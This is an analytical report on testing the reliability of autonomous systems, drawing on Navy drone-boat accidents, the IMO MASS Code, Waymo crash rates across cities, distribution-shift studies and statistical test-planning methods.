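Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, describes two accidents during US Navy tests. In July 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled off the California coast. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another uncrewed boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat approached at high speed and hit a wave before riding up onto the stalled one. The other accident happened a few weeks earlier, when an uncrewed vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain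 was rescued and declined medical attention.

One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and software from another supplier. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment, so this explanation rests on a single unnamed source.

Mechanical faults can also end a voyage. One forced the Mayflower Autonomous Ship, a research vessel, to abandon its first Atlantic crossing in 2021. The ship reached North America in 2022, but only after generator and electrical faults forced it to divert.

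| Event | Software | Mechanical or electrical | Human | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision off California, 2025 | Glitch on the stalled boat; poor communication between systems | None reported | Error reported, but not described | Why the moving boat didn't avoid the stalled one |
| Support boat capsized, 2025 | Poor communication between systems | None reported | Error reported, but not described | Why the towed vessel accelerated |
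| Mayflower crossings, 2021–22 | None reported | Mechanical, generator and electrical faults | None reported | None |

The unexplained column matters most to a buyer. If the moving boat failed to detect a stationary hull, it needs better perception. If it detected the hull but never received an order to stop, the connection between the two suppliers' software needs work. The published accounts also give no operating hours, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

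### Losing satellite navigation

Interference with satellite navigation affects many ships for the same reason, whereas two boats on the same test range can fail for unrelated reasons. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals with noise, so a receiver can't determine its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver may report a wrong position without indicating an error. In June 2017, receivers on about 20 ships in the Black Sea showed the ships at an airport.

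One satellite receiver often supplies the position used by several systems on a ship, including the electronic chart and the transponder that tells other ships where it is. A jammer can therefore leave the crew unsure of the ship's position and deprive nearby ships of that information. A second satellite receiver may not help, because it relies on similar signals in the same place. Radar, cameras and depth soundings are better backups because they don't depend on satellites.

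How much time a ship has to correct a navigation error depends on where it is. Suppose a current of half a knot pushes a ship sideways and its software can't detect the drift. After an hour the ship is half a nautical mile off course, which rarely matters in mid-ocean. A ship in the centre of a channel 400 metres wide would reach the edge in about 13 minutes. However, radar and cameras can use landmarks near the coast, which are almost absent in the open sea.

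The number of ships affected at once also matters. Suppose 50 ships are in a strait, and each loses its position for one hour in every 1,000. If the losses are independent, two or more ships will be without a position in only about one hour in 840. If a jammer causes all the losses, all 50 ships lose their positions in the same hour. Each ship loses its position equally often in both cases, but a shore centre that could easily help one ship might be unable to help 50 at once.

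### What the MASS Code requires

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for ships that can operate with varying degrees of independence from people, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. IMO invites governments to apply it voluntarily from 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, a mandatory version should follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032, after a phase of gathering experience. The code covers cargo ships and excludes warships, so it would not have applied to the Navy's test boats.

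The code sets out an operating domain at two levels. Each automated system has its own limits, such as a maximum wind speed, and must be able to detect when it is outside them. The ship as a whole has an "operational envelope", which covers its area of operation, traffic, weather, communications and the division of work between people and machines. What happens next depends on which limit the ship has crossed:

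| Situation | Code's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One system is outside its limits, but the ship is still within its envelope | Degraded state | A camera fails in clear weather and radar is enough |
| The ship leaves its envelope | Fallback state | Fog closes in as well, so the ship slows down or holds its position |
| The planned fallback is no longer enough | Contingency plan | The ship begins to drift towards rocks and the master calls for tugs |

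The examples are only illustrations, because the code leaves the choice of fallback to each ship's designers. They must define it in advance, make it testable and assess its risks, and a ship may need more than one independent fallback. The ship must also enter a fallback state, when necessary, if it loses communication with the shore. The choice of fallback matters because holding position may be safe in open water but dangerous in a busy channel.

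Every ship must also have a human master with the means to intervene. The master must be aboard if other people are, but can otherwise work from a centre on shore. Operating data must be kept for at least 30 days and given to investigators on request, which should make it easier to separate software, mechanical and human causes than it was after the Navy's accidents.

The code deals thoroughly with two of the four parts of a reliability claim, the operating domain and human help. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of test hours. The standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, and the developer and the national authority agree on how to judge this.

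Its treatment of simultaneous failures is also incomplete. Designers have to consider foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once, which should include jamming. But the risk assessment covers one ship and its functions, and a fallback that is safe for one ship may not be safe for 50. If jamming makes every ship in a strait stop, they could block the channel. The code does require a staffing plan for shore centres that operate several ships, and a national authority could use that plan to ask what would happen if all the ships needed help at once.

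### Scattered and simultaneous failures

These cases suggest that failures tend to coincide more in uniform environments than in varied ones. Units in a uniform environment are more likely to depend on the same format, signal or program, so one fault can stop them together. Where the environment varies, units meet different problems at different times.

The difference doesn't appear in an average. Suppose each of n units has a probability p of being out of action in a given hour, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The average number out of action is np, whatever the correlation. The variance is

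np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For the 50 ships in the strait, the average number of losses is 0.05. The standard deviation is 0.22 if the losses are independent (ρ = 0) and 1.58, seven times as large, if they always coincide (ρ = 1).

| Case | Environment | What the units shared | How failures arrived | Fits the pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK flight planning, 2023 | Uniform | One program and an identical backup | Across the network at once | Yes |
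| Satellite interference | Open sea or coast | One set of signals | Across an area at once | Partly |
| Waymo in freeway work zones | Mostly uniform | Software and a closed lane | Several cars on the same day | Yes |
| Waymo and school buses | Diverse | One software release | Fault spread across the fleet; incidents scattered | Partly |
| Epic's sepsis alert | Diverse | One product, with local data | Performance differed by hospital | Yes |
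| Navy test boats | Test areas at sea | Unclear | Separate accidents | No |

City streets are diverse, but a shared update still gave most of Waymo's fleet the school-bus fault. The variety of the streets only meant that cars met stopped buses at different times. Interference can disable ships in a crowded, varied port as easily as on an empty sea. So what vehicles or ships share seems to matter more than how uniform their surroundings are.

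The UK failure supports this reading. If each region of British airspace had used a converter from a different manufacturer, the same flight plan might have stopped one and passed safely through the others, even though the traffic would have been just as uniform. Standard formats made a single national converter practical, but they didn't require its backup to use the same code.

Units fail at the same time only if they share a weakness and a trigger reaches them together. Environmental diversity can make the triggers arrive at different times, but it doesn't remove the shared weakness. The six cases are well-known incidents, not a representative sample, so they support a tendency at most. A buyer can check this risk by asking the maker for the largest number of units that one update, lost signal or bad input could stop at once.

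## Does measured diversity predict where claims fail?

Most of the failed AI claims on record come from city streets, hospitals and fields, which are more varied than airways and shipping lanes. This is consistent with the hypothesis that the gap between claimed and observed reliability grows with diversity, but other differences between the sectors could also explain the pattern.

### Comparing the sectors

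| | City driving | Hospitals | Farms and field robots | Air traffic | Shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | High | High | High | Low, with rare surprises | Low at sea, high near ports |
| Pace of change | Hours (road works) to weeks (software) | Months to years (equipment, habits) | Days (mud) to weeks (crops) | Slow, though drones are arriving | Slow at sea, faster near ports |
| Control over the environment | Little | Partial, and different at each hospital | Little in fields, strong in factories | Strong | Little at sea, partial in ports |
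| Exposure behind the AI record | 271 million miles, one company | 922,754 patients for one alert | Mostly small trials | Almost none | A few voyages and test boats |
| Strictness of approval | State permits, federal recalls | Largely each hospital's decision | Largely the buyer's decision | Strict, before use | Voluntary code since July 2026 |
| Failure reporting | Compulsory, even for minor crashes | Occasional independent studies | Research papers and complaints | Detailed investigations | Mostly press accounts |

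The diversity row is a judgement, because the available scores have no common unit. There are only five sectors, and they differ in so many ways that almost any explanation will fit.

A bigger problem is that the gap between claimed and observed error rates can't be calculated for the uniform sectors. Both rates are available for Epic's hospital tools and the plant-disease network, but not for AI in shipping or air traffic, where little AI is in use.

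Even if aviation had more AI, its strict approval process would bias the comparison. Suppose makers offer the same ten systems to two sectors with identical environments, and only two of the systems have claims that will hold up. If one sector's regulator identifies and approves just those two, that sector would have no failed claims, while a sector that admits all ten would have eight.

Reporting rules can distort the comparison just as much. Because Waymo must report even trivial damage, it has recently had about 5.6 reported crashes per million miles, roughly 500 times its rate for crashes with a serious injury or death. A sector that records only disasters will therefore look far safer than one that also records minor damage.

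### The case for control

The rival explanation is that claims fail where nobody controls the environment. The best argument for it is that diversity alone doesn't change a system's failure rate. The rate can change at a new site in three ways: conditions occur in different proportions, their meaning changes, or untested conditions appear. If a new site has the same 10,000 conditions in the same proportions as the old site, and the system handles each one as well as before, the failure rate will be the same.

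Control can prevent all three changes. A limit on traffic keeps the shares steady, standard phrases keep meanings fixed, and a fence keeps untested conditions out. On this view, failed claims and diversity occur together only because uncontrolled places tend to be diverse.

The best reply is that a test of a given length covers a smaller share of the conditions at a more diverse site. A test of 1,000 random encounters will almost certainly include every condition at a site with ten equally common ones, but it will miss about 90% of them at a site with 10,000. The measured failure rate will still be right on average, because the test samples the site at random, but the developer will know much less about what happens if the proportions change. The two explanations may therefore be partly compatible, with diversity determining how much damage a change can do and control determining how likely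 the change is.

Hospitals provide some evidence for control. Mass General Brigham's locally trained sepsis model performed about equally well in very different hospitals under one management. The performance of Epic's second model varied more across four separate health systems, all of them large. However, Epic's first model, built elsewhere, gave uneven results at nine hospitals in a single network. Common management may help mainly when the training data come from the same organisation.

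Control can also cause problems, as when police close a freeway lane or each hospital sets its own laboratory routines. So control is useful only when it keeps conditions the same in testing and in use.

### Crash rates in four cities

A comparison within one sector can hold the company, the reporting rules and most of the software constant. The most direct test of this kind is Jang (2026), *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, which studies how an insurer can price liability insurance for robotaxis in a city where they have never driven.

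Jang collected 648 Waymo crashes from federal reports covering June 2025 to April 2026, and estimated that the fleet drove about 116 million miles in that time. Crash rates per million miles were 6.98 in San Francisco, 2.9 in Phoenix, 7.23 in Los Angeles and 10.15 in Austin. These are much higher than Waymo's injury rates because they include very minor crashes.

To measure similarity, Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 cells, each about 460 metres across. Each cell's features included its roads, junctions, traffic signals, population, land use and record of fatal crashes. A neural network learned to place cells close together if human drivers crashed about equally often in them. Each city's position was the average of its cells' positions, and the distance between two cities' positions gave their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Boston and San Francisco, for example, scored 0.87.

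Jang then left out one city at a time, fitted each model to the other three, and predicted the number of crashes in the city left out. A model's score is the sum, over the four cities, of the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual number. Scores closer to zero are better. A model given every city's exact rate would score about −14.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| One pooled rate for all cities | −133.2 |
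| Cities differ, with no similarity measure | −28.2 |
| Similarity based on human crash frequency | −29.6 |
| Learned similarity | −30.2 |
| Similarity based on the raw features | −30.2 |

Allowing cities to differ helped a great deal, but measuring their similarity did not. The learned measure rated Austin and Phoenix as very similar (0.91), although they had the highest and lowest crash rates in the data.

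Four cities are too few to reject the idea. The ranking of the models that allowed for city differences changed when Jang reran the calculation. In simulations where crash rates followed the learned similarity, about a quarter of four-city tests still showed no benefit. Jang estimated that a test would need about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of showing that the learned measure beats the one based on raw features. This estimate is probably too low, because the simulation assumes that the learned measure is correct.

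The federal reports don't include miles, so Jang divided the total mileage among the cities in proportion to the miles Waymo had driven in each through December 2025. This gives Phoenix too many miles, because much of its driving happened before the study began, and Austin too few, because its service grew recently. A better division would use only the miles driven between June 2025 and June 2026. EVMagz reports Waymo's totals for June 2025.

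| City | Crashes | Jang's miles (millions) | Jang's rate | Miles using recent shares (millions) | Rate using recent shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 36.5 | 6.9 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 31.8 | 4.2 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 35.2 | 5.3 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 12.4 | 6.0 |

With the recent shares, the highest rate is 1.7 times the lowest instead of 3.5 times, and Austin is no longer the worst city. The score for a single pooled rate improves from −133 to about −38. Allowing for city differences probably still helps, since the difference between San Francisco and Phoenix is too large to be chance. But the improvement is at most about 24 points, compared with the 105 Jang found.

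The total of 116 million miles also looks too low. Waymo had driven 96 million miles by June 2025 and more than 220 million by its March 2026 update, according to EVWire. It therefore drove about 124 million miles between those dates, which cover only part of Jang's period. A higher total would lower every city's rate but leave the ratios between them unchanged.

Jang's model includes an effect for each of three software versions, one of which accounts for about 99% of the crashes. By the model's estimates, this version crashes 14 to 16 times as often as the others. That estimate depends on how many miles each version drove, and Jang doesn't explain where the mileage figures came from. If the calculation gave each version equal miles, the one that did nearly all the driving would look dangerous simply because it drove more.

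Jang's median forecasts for new cities are 0.68 crashes per million miles in Miami, 1.18 in Boston and 0.98 in Denver, all far below the lowest rate in any observed city. They are probably this low because the forecasting formula leaves out the version effect, which multiplies the rate by about six for the main version. Including it gives much more plausible rates of roughly 4.2, 7.2 and 6.0. An insurer who relied on the published Boston forecast could see five minor crashes in the first million miles as a disaster, when that number would be normal for this fleet.

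A prediction interval is a simpler forecast that needs no similarity score. Applied to the four recalculated rates, the method used earlier for hospitals gives a range of about 2.6 to 12 crashes per million miles for a fifth city. This range is wide, but much narrower than Jang's interval for Boston, whose upper end is 58 times its lower end.

Waymo's rates of more serious crashes vary even less between cities. Across five cities, human drivers have between 1.23 and 2.77 airbag-deployment crashes per million miles. Waymo reports rates between 0.23 and 0.32 for its own fleet, a spread that could be due to chance. For crashes with any injury, the cities' human and Waymo rates have a rank correlation of only 0.1. A measure trained on human crashes, such as Jang's, may therefore capture differences between cities that matter little for self-driving software.

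These figures also allow a rough test of the gap. If Waymo had claimed that its injury-crash rate in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, 0.68 per million miles, would also hold in Austin and Atlanta, the gap would have been 0.8 in Austin and 1.2 in Atlanta, where 1 means the claim was exact. Both 95% intervals (0.4 to 1.4 and 0.5 to 2.5) include 1, so the data are consistent with the claim, though 18 crashes are too few to test it precisely.

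Early results from a new city can mislead. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that, from 2021 to 2024, Austin was the only one of four markets where Waymo had a higher rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers. But Waymo had driven only 3.2 million miles there by June 2025, so the result was based on very little driving. Austin now has the lowest injury-crash rate of the five cities.

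### Larger shifts and larger losses

Other studies measure the distance between two datasets and compare it with how much performance a system loses between them. Distance predicts the loss fairly well when one kind of change becomes more severe, but it often fails when comparing different kinds of change.

In traffic-signal control, measured differences in traffic were strongly related to longer travel times at one simulated junction. In *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, Tonguz and Taschin (2025) used traffic from 7 to 8 a.m. to train software to control a junction in Orem, Utah. They then measured the distance between the shares of vehicles making each movement, such as a left turn, in that hour and at other times. Each increase of 0.02 in this distance lengthened travel time by 42% on average. An extra 500 vehicles per hour lengthened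 it by 76%, but the distance doesn't measure traffic volume.

| Hour | Distance from training hour | Travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 a.m. | 0 | 74 |
| 9–10 a.m. | 0.032 | 221 |
| 2–3 p.m. | 0.067 | 315 |
| 5–6 p.m. | 0.069 | 635 |

The last two hours have almost the same distance, but travel time in the second is twice as long as in the first. Tonguz and Taschin suggest that a city could stop using the software at a distance of 0.04, where they expect travel time to have roughly doubled. That rule would have left the software running at 9 a.m., when travel time had already tripled.

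A similar pattern appears among chatbot users. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained language models on real requests from one period, group of users or region, and tested them on requests from another. They compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on requests from the same source as the test, using a third model as the judge.

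| What changed | Similarity of requests (1 = identical) | Comparisons lost |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% |

As the delay between training and testing grew, similarity fell and losses rose, as the hypothesis predicts. But a change of user group produced about the same losses as a change of region, even though requests were far more similar between user groups than between regions. The 44% for time isn't directly comparable with the other two results, because both models in that test could learn from the same early months. In the other two tests, the outside model won surprisingly few comparisons, only 1–2%, so it is worth checking whether the models differed in some other way.

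*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 10 prediction methods, 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. Each method uses unlabelled data to predict which models will do best on a new dataset. *ODP-Bench* counts a method as effective if its ranking of the models has a correlation above 0.7 with the true ranking. The methods met that standard in 104 of 288 tests (36%).

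Nine of the ten methods worked on two sets of images with artificial damage such as blur. None worked on two collections of wildlife photographs from new camera locations, and only one worked on a difficult subgroup of chest X-rays. One method had a correlation of 0.80 on tissue images from a new hospital but −0.79 on the X-rays, where it tended to rank the worst models highest. Yu and colleagues attribute such failures to shortcuts. For example, if most of the blond people in a model's training images are women, the model may misclassify blond men with high confidence, and a method that relies on that confidence will also be wrong.

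These results are about choosing the best model for one site. Success at that doesn't guarantee success at choosing the best site for a given model, so a buyer who already has a model and needs to choose a site needs a different test.

In *Anticipating the Optimism Gap*, Baweja (2026) studied detectors of satellite-navigation interference, which matter to shipping, and tried to predict how much a detector's AUROC would fall in harder conditions, using only its scores in the original ones. The predictions explained 47% of the variation between detectors in simulation, but only 11% in a field trial where the receiver began to move. For a type of attack that the prediction model had not seen, they were worse than guessing the average loss. In simulation, detectors that combined five signals lost less than half as much AUROC as those that used one.

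### When a large shift is harmless

A large change in the inputs may do no harm. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a tumour-recognition model on tissue images from two hospitals with different scanners. By two common measures, each hospital's images were about 25 times as far from the reference images as samples of the reference images were from each other. By a third measure, the second hospital's images were twice as far away as the first's. Yet the model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital and rose slightly at the second.

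The model's confidence was a better guide. At the first hospital, its predicted probabilities clustered around 50%, while at the second they stayed well separated. But this comparison involves only two hospitals, however many images came from each. Confidence is also misleading when a model gives a wrong answer a high probability, as other pathology models sometimes did.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, studied 14 changes in data for models that make predictions from tables of records. They classed seven as harmful because accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points. Maximum mean discrepancy, one of the standard distance measures, raised an alarm in 68–100% of trials with harmful changes. It also raised an alarm in every trial for five of the seven harmless changes, including one where accuracy rose by 9.4 points.

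The reason is simple if the right answer for each input stays the same. Let M be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. The error rate then changes by

(share of new inputs in M) − (share of old inputs in M).

Suppose a model is wrong only for patients with kidney disease, who make up 5% of the patients at the old hospital. At a second hospital, the patients are ten years older but 5% of them still have kidney disease, so the inputs look very different but the error rate is the same. A third hospital matches the old one except that 10% of its patients have kidney disease. Its inputs look similar, but the error rate doubles. A distance measure includes every difference in the inputs, but only a change in the share of inputs in M affects the error rate.

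Nguyen and colleagues developed a monitor that raised fewer false alarms overall, but two of the harmless changes still triggered false alarms in at least 92% of trials. They argue that no monitor based on the inputs alone can track harm perfectly.

Estimating the error rate directly from unlabelled data has similar limits. Mishra and Liu (2025) note that many earlier estimates are too optimistic when the shift is large, which is when a buyer most needs them to be right. Their method, *ODD* (unrelated to the driving term), trains a second model to agree with the first on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. If the two can disagree widely, the old data don't rule out large errors at the new site. In practice, the method assumes that each input has the same right answer at both sites, so it can't detect cases where the right answer has changed.

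### What an assessor can use a score for

| Use of a diversity or distance score | Support |
|---|---|
| Deciding which sites or inputs to examine first | Reasonable, if false alarms are cheap |
| Tracking one known kind of change at one site | Some, after checking the score against local results |
| Choosing between models for a new site | Good for artificial image damage, poor for subgroups |
| Approving a new site without any labelled cases | None |
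| Converting a distance into a failure rate at a new site | None |
| Ranking whole sectors by how far to trust their claims | None |

A high diversity score is a reason to investigate, but testing is still needed when the score is low. If a hospital's data look unusual, an assessor might have specialists spend a few days labeling 200 cases and find nothing wrong. If the data look familiar and the assessor approves the system without having any cases labeled, a change in what a test result means could go unnoticed for months.

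A score is also more useful once a site has checked it against its own failures. For example, a warehouse could compare its robot's weekly failures with the share of unfamiliar packages over several months. If failures rise with that share, the warehouse has evidence for using the share as a warning sign, though only in that building and for that kind of change.

### A fair test of the hypothesis

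A fair test would stay within one sector and use the same software version at every site. Before seeing any results, the researchers would record the maker's claimed failure rate, a diversity score and a separate score for control. They would then measure the difference between the claimed and observed failure rates at each site, and check whether either score predicts that difference at sites not used to fit the prediction.

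For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between diversity and the gap, a study would need about 14 sites if the correlation is 0.7, 29 if it is 0.5 and 85 if it is 0.3. It would be easier to find that many sites among hospitals than among robotaxi deployments.

The study also needs roughly 96 failures at each site to measure the failure rate there to within about 20%. At Waymo's rate for injury crashes, that would take 143 million miles of driving in every city. Counting all reported crashes would reduce this to about 17 million miles per city, but many of those crashes would be trivial.

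The researchers would also have to separate diversity from control. Choosing sites where the two don't go together would help, but changing the control directly is better. A company with 40 similar warehouses could pick 20 at random, keep their lighting constant and keep visitors out, while leaving the range of goods unchanged. If the gap shrank in those 20, control would be the cause, and the company would know roughly how much the extra rules had improved reliability.

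## Deciding how much to test, and where

No diversity score can replace testing a system where it will be used, so an assessor needs a test plan. The plan has to specify how much use to observe, at how many sites and in which conditions. It also needs a rule for when to stop looking for unlisted conditions and a list of the tests that can be run in simulation or on a closed course.

### Step 1: Work out how much use supports the rate

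If a system fails at a steady rate r, the chance that it gets through n hours without failing is e<sup>−rn</sup>. That chance drops to 5% when rn is about 3. A test with no failures therefore supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that

failure rate ≤ 3/n.

By the rule of three, running for 3,000 hours without a failure supports the claim that a delivery robot fails no more than once per 1,000 hours. A robot that fails once per 1,000 hours on average would still pass this test one time in 20.

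The 3 depends on the confidence level. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain that ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle is broken, uses the same formula but doesn't require a particular confidence level. Its worked example uses 67%, which reduces the 3 to 1.1. At that level, a system exactly at the limit would have a one-in-three chance of passing.

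Waymo has no recorded serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.045 such crashes per million miles in Los Angeles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta the limit is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo would need about 13.6 million miles there without such a crash to bring the limit down to the human rate.

Deaths are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than American drivers, who caused 1.09 per 100 million miles. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 mph. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

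The first of those distances, 275 million miles, is now within reach. Waymo's cars had covered 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026 (Ashraf, 2026, *Alphabet's Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone*), and 271 million by June. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in June, 275 million miles takes about 16 months and 8.8 billion takes 42 years. But Waymo's total doesn't settle the question about deaths, because 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. A single death would raise the required distance to 435 million. The human rate also includes freeways, which Waymo's total leaves out.

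A claim meant to hold in each of ten conditions requires the full amount of testing in each one. For the delivery robot, that is 3,000 hours per condition, or 30,000 in all. If the maker spread 3,000 hours evenly over the ten conditions, each would get 300 hours, enough to support only a claim of at most 10 failures per 1,000 hours. For Kalra and Paddock's death rate, testing all ten conditions would take 2.75 billion miles.

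Requiring ten clean records also fails many good systems. The table shows a robot whose true failure rate is a tenth of the limit in every condition. Allowing a few failures makes the test longer but makes that robot much more likely to pass. A robot whose failure rate is at or above the limit in any condition still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Failures allowed per condition | Hours per condition | Hours for ten conditions | Chance that the good robot passes all ten |
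|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 5% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 47,400 | 42% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 | 77% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 77,500 | 92% |

The assessor has to choose a row before the test starts. A maker who can restart a failed test without changing the robot will pass eventually. With ten attempts at the 3,000-hour test, a robot exactly at the limit has a 40% chance of at least one clean run. Sequential tests let an assessor check results as they arrive, but they rarely shorten a strict test. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, the best-known sequential test could require less distance than the simple test's minimum only if it failed more than 90% of the good systems it is designed to recognise.

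### Step 2: Choose the number of sites

If an assessor tests n cases at each of K sites, the variance of the average result is

τ²/K + σ²/(Kn),

where τ is the standard deviation between sites and σ² is the variance of a single case within a site. More cases shrink only the second term.

Epic's second sepsis model had a between-site spread of 0.42 on the log-odds scale. Suppose another hospital tool's failure rate varies by the same amount around an average of 10%. Even with unlimited cases, the standard error of the average is 0.42/√4, or 0.21, with 4 hospitals and 0.105 with 16. With limited cases, σ² is about 1/(0.1 × 0.9), or 11.1, which gives these results:

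| Hospitals | Cases at each | Total cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.211 |
| 16 | 250 | 4,000 | 0.117 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.085 |

Collecting ten times as many cases at the same four hospitals barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 4,000 cases over 16 hospitals nearly halves it. Similarly, training robots in more places helped more than recording extra demonstrations in the same places.

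Opening a site costs money, so the best number of cases per site depends on prices:

n = √[(cost of a site / cost of a case) × (σ²/τ²)].

If a hospital costs $50,000 to set up and a specialist charges $20 to label a case, n is about 400 cases per hospital. A budget of $1 million then pays for 17 hospitals and gives a standard error of 0.11. The same money spent on four hospitals with 10,000 cases each would give a standard error of 0.21.

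Testing at 4 hospitals, with plenty of cases, gives a 95% prediction interval of about 2% to 33% for the failure rate at the next hospital. Testing at 16 narrows the interval to 4% to 22%. Testing at hundreds would narrow it only to about 5% to 20%, because the hospitals themselves differ. After 15 or 20 sites, the money is usually better spent on a local check at the hospital that wants the tool.

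### Step 3: Divide the tests between conditions

If the aim is a precise overall failure rate, tests should go where they reduce the uncertainty most. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives condition *i* this share of the tests:

p<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub> / (p<sub>1</sub>s<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>s<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>s<sub>n</sub>), with s<sub>i</sub> = √[r<sub>i</sub>(1 − r<sub>i</sub>)].

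Here p<sub>i</sub> is condition i's share of use at the deployment site, and r<sub>i</sub> is a first guess at the system's failure rate under that condition.

| | Hard condition | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use, p | 10% | 90% |
| Failure rate, r | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Standard deviation, s | 0.0995 | 0.0100 |
| p × s | 0.00995 | 0.00900 |
| Share of tests | 53% | 47% |

The hard condition gets more than five times as many tests as it would if tests were divided in proportion to use. The estimate of the overall failure rate is then as precise as it would be with three times as many tests in total, divided in proportion to use.

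When calculating the overall failure rate, the assessor must weight the rate in each condition by that condition's natural share of use. The true overall rate here is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 1.1 failures per 1,000 uses. Dividing all failures by all tests would give 5.3 per 1,000, nearly five times too high. A maker who tests mostly in easy conditions and doesn't reweight will understate the failure rate.

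The first guesses usually come from a small pilot. If the pilot finds no failures in a condition, the guess for r<sub>i</sub> is 0 and the formula gives that condition no tests. The rule of three gives a safer guess, which is 1% after 300 trials without a failure.

Failures can also differ in how much harm they do. Multiplying each p<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub> by the average harm per failure accounts for this. If a failure in the hard condition is five times as harmful as one elsewhere, that condition's share of the tests rises from 53% to 85%.

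Neyman allocation doesn't guarantee enough evidence for a separate claim about each condition. If the contract includes such claims, each condition should get its Neyman share or the amount from step 1, whichever is larger.

### Step 4: Decide when to stop looking for new conditions

The first three steps cover only conditions that somebody has listed. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking, measures how much is still missing:

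chance that the next observation is a new kind = f<sub>1</sub>/N,

where N is the number of observations and f<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why this works, imagine removing one observation from the log and asking whether the rest contain another of its kind. The answer is no only if that kind appears once, so f<sub>1</sub>/N is the share of observations that would have been new.

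Suppose a delivery robot logs 10,000 encounters on pavements, and these fall into 400 kinds, 60 of which appear only once. The chance that the next encounter is a new kind is about 60/10,000, or 0.6%. If 30 kinds appear twice, the standard error of that estimate is roughly √(60 + 2 × 30)/10,000, or 0.11 percentage points.

Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on how often the robot fails in new kinds of situations. If it fails in 10% of them, they add 0.006 × 0.1 = 0.0006 failures per encounter, or 0.6 per 1,000. That is more than half the limit if the claim is 1 failure per 1,000 encounters. To keep new kinds of situations to a tenth of the limit at the same 10% failure rate, the team should continue until f<sub>1</sub>/N falls below 0.1%.

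After a billion test miles, a developer can also use the estimate to distinguish Koopman's two imaginary worlds from the test log alone. In the world with 100 kinds of surprise, almost no kind appears only once in the log, so the list is nearly complete. In the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises in the log are the only one of their kind, so about 99% of future surprises will be of a new kind.

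All of this assumes that the observations are a random sample of future use. If a robot passes the same roadworks every day for a fortnight, counting them 14 times instead of once would make the list look more complete than it is. The team can't use a summer sample to estimate how much is missing in winter. Tests that deliberately favour hard conditions, as in step 3, aren't a random sample either, so the team needs a separate random sample of ordinary use.

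### Step 5: Decide what simulation and closed courses can replace

| Method | What it can replace | What still needs field data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Repeated runs of known conditions; near misses too dangerous to stage; the first check of new software | Conditions that nobody has modelled; how common each condition is |
| Closed course | Waiting for rare events that people can stage, such as a box in the road | How the public behaves; how common each event is |
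| Replay of old hospital records | Checking what an alert would have flagged | How staff respond to the alert |

On a closed course, testers can stage events instead of driving until they occur. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) gives a simplified example in which a car must hit fewer than one stationary object per 100,000 km. By the rule of three, testing this directly would take 300,000 km without a collision. The alternative is to show separately that objects appear less than once per 100 km and that the car fails to brake in time for fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. Multiplying 0.01 objects per km by a failure rate of 0.001 gives the target of one collision per 100,000 km.

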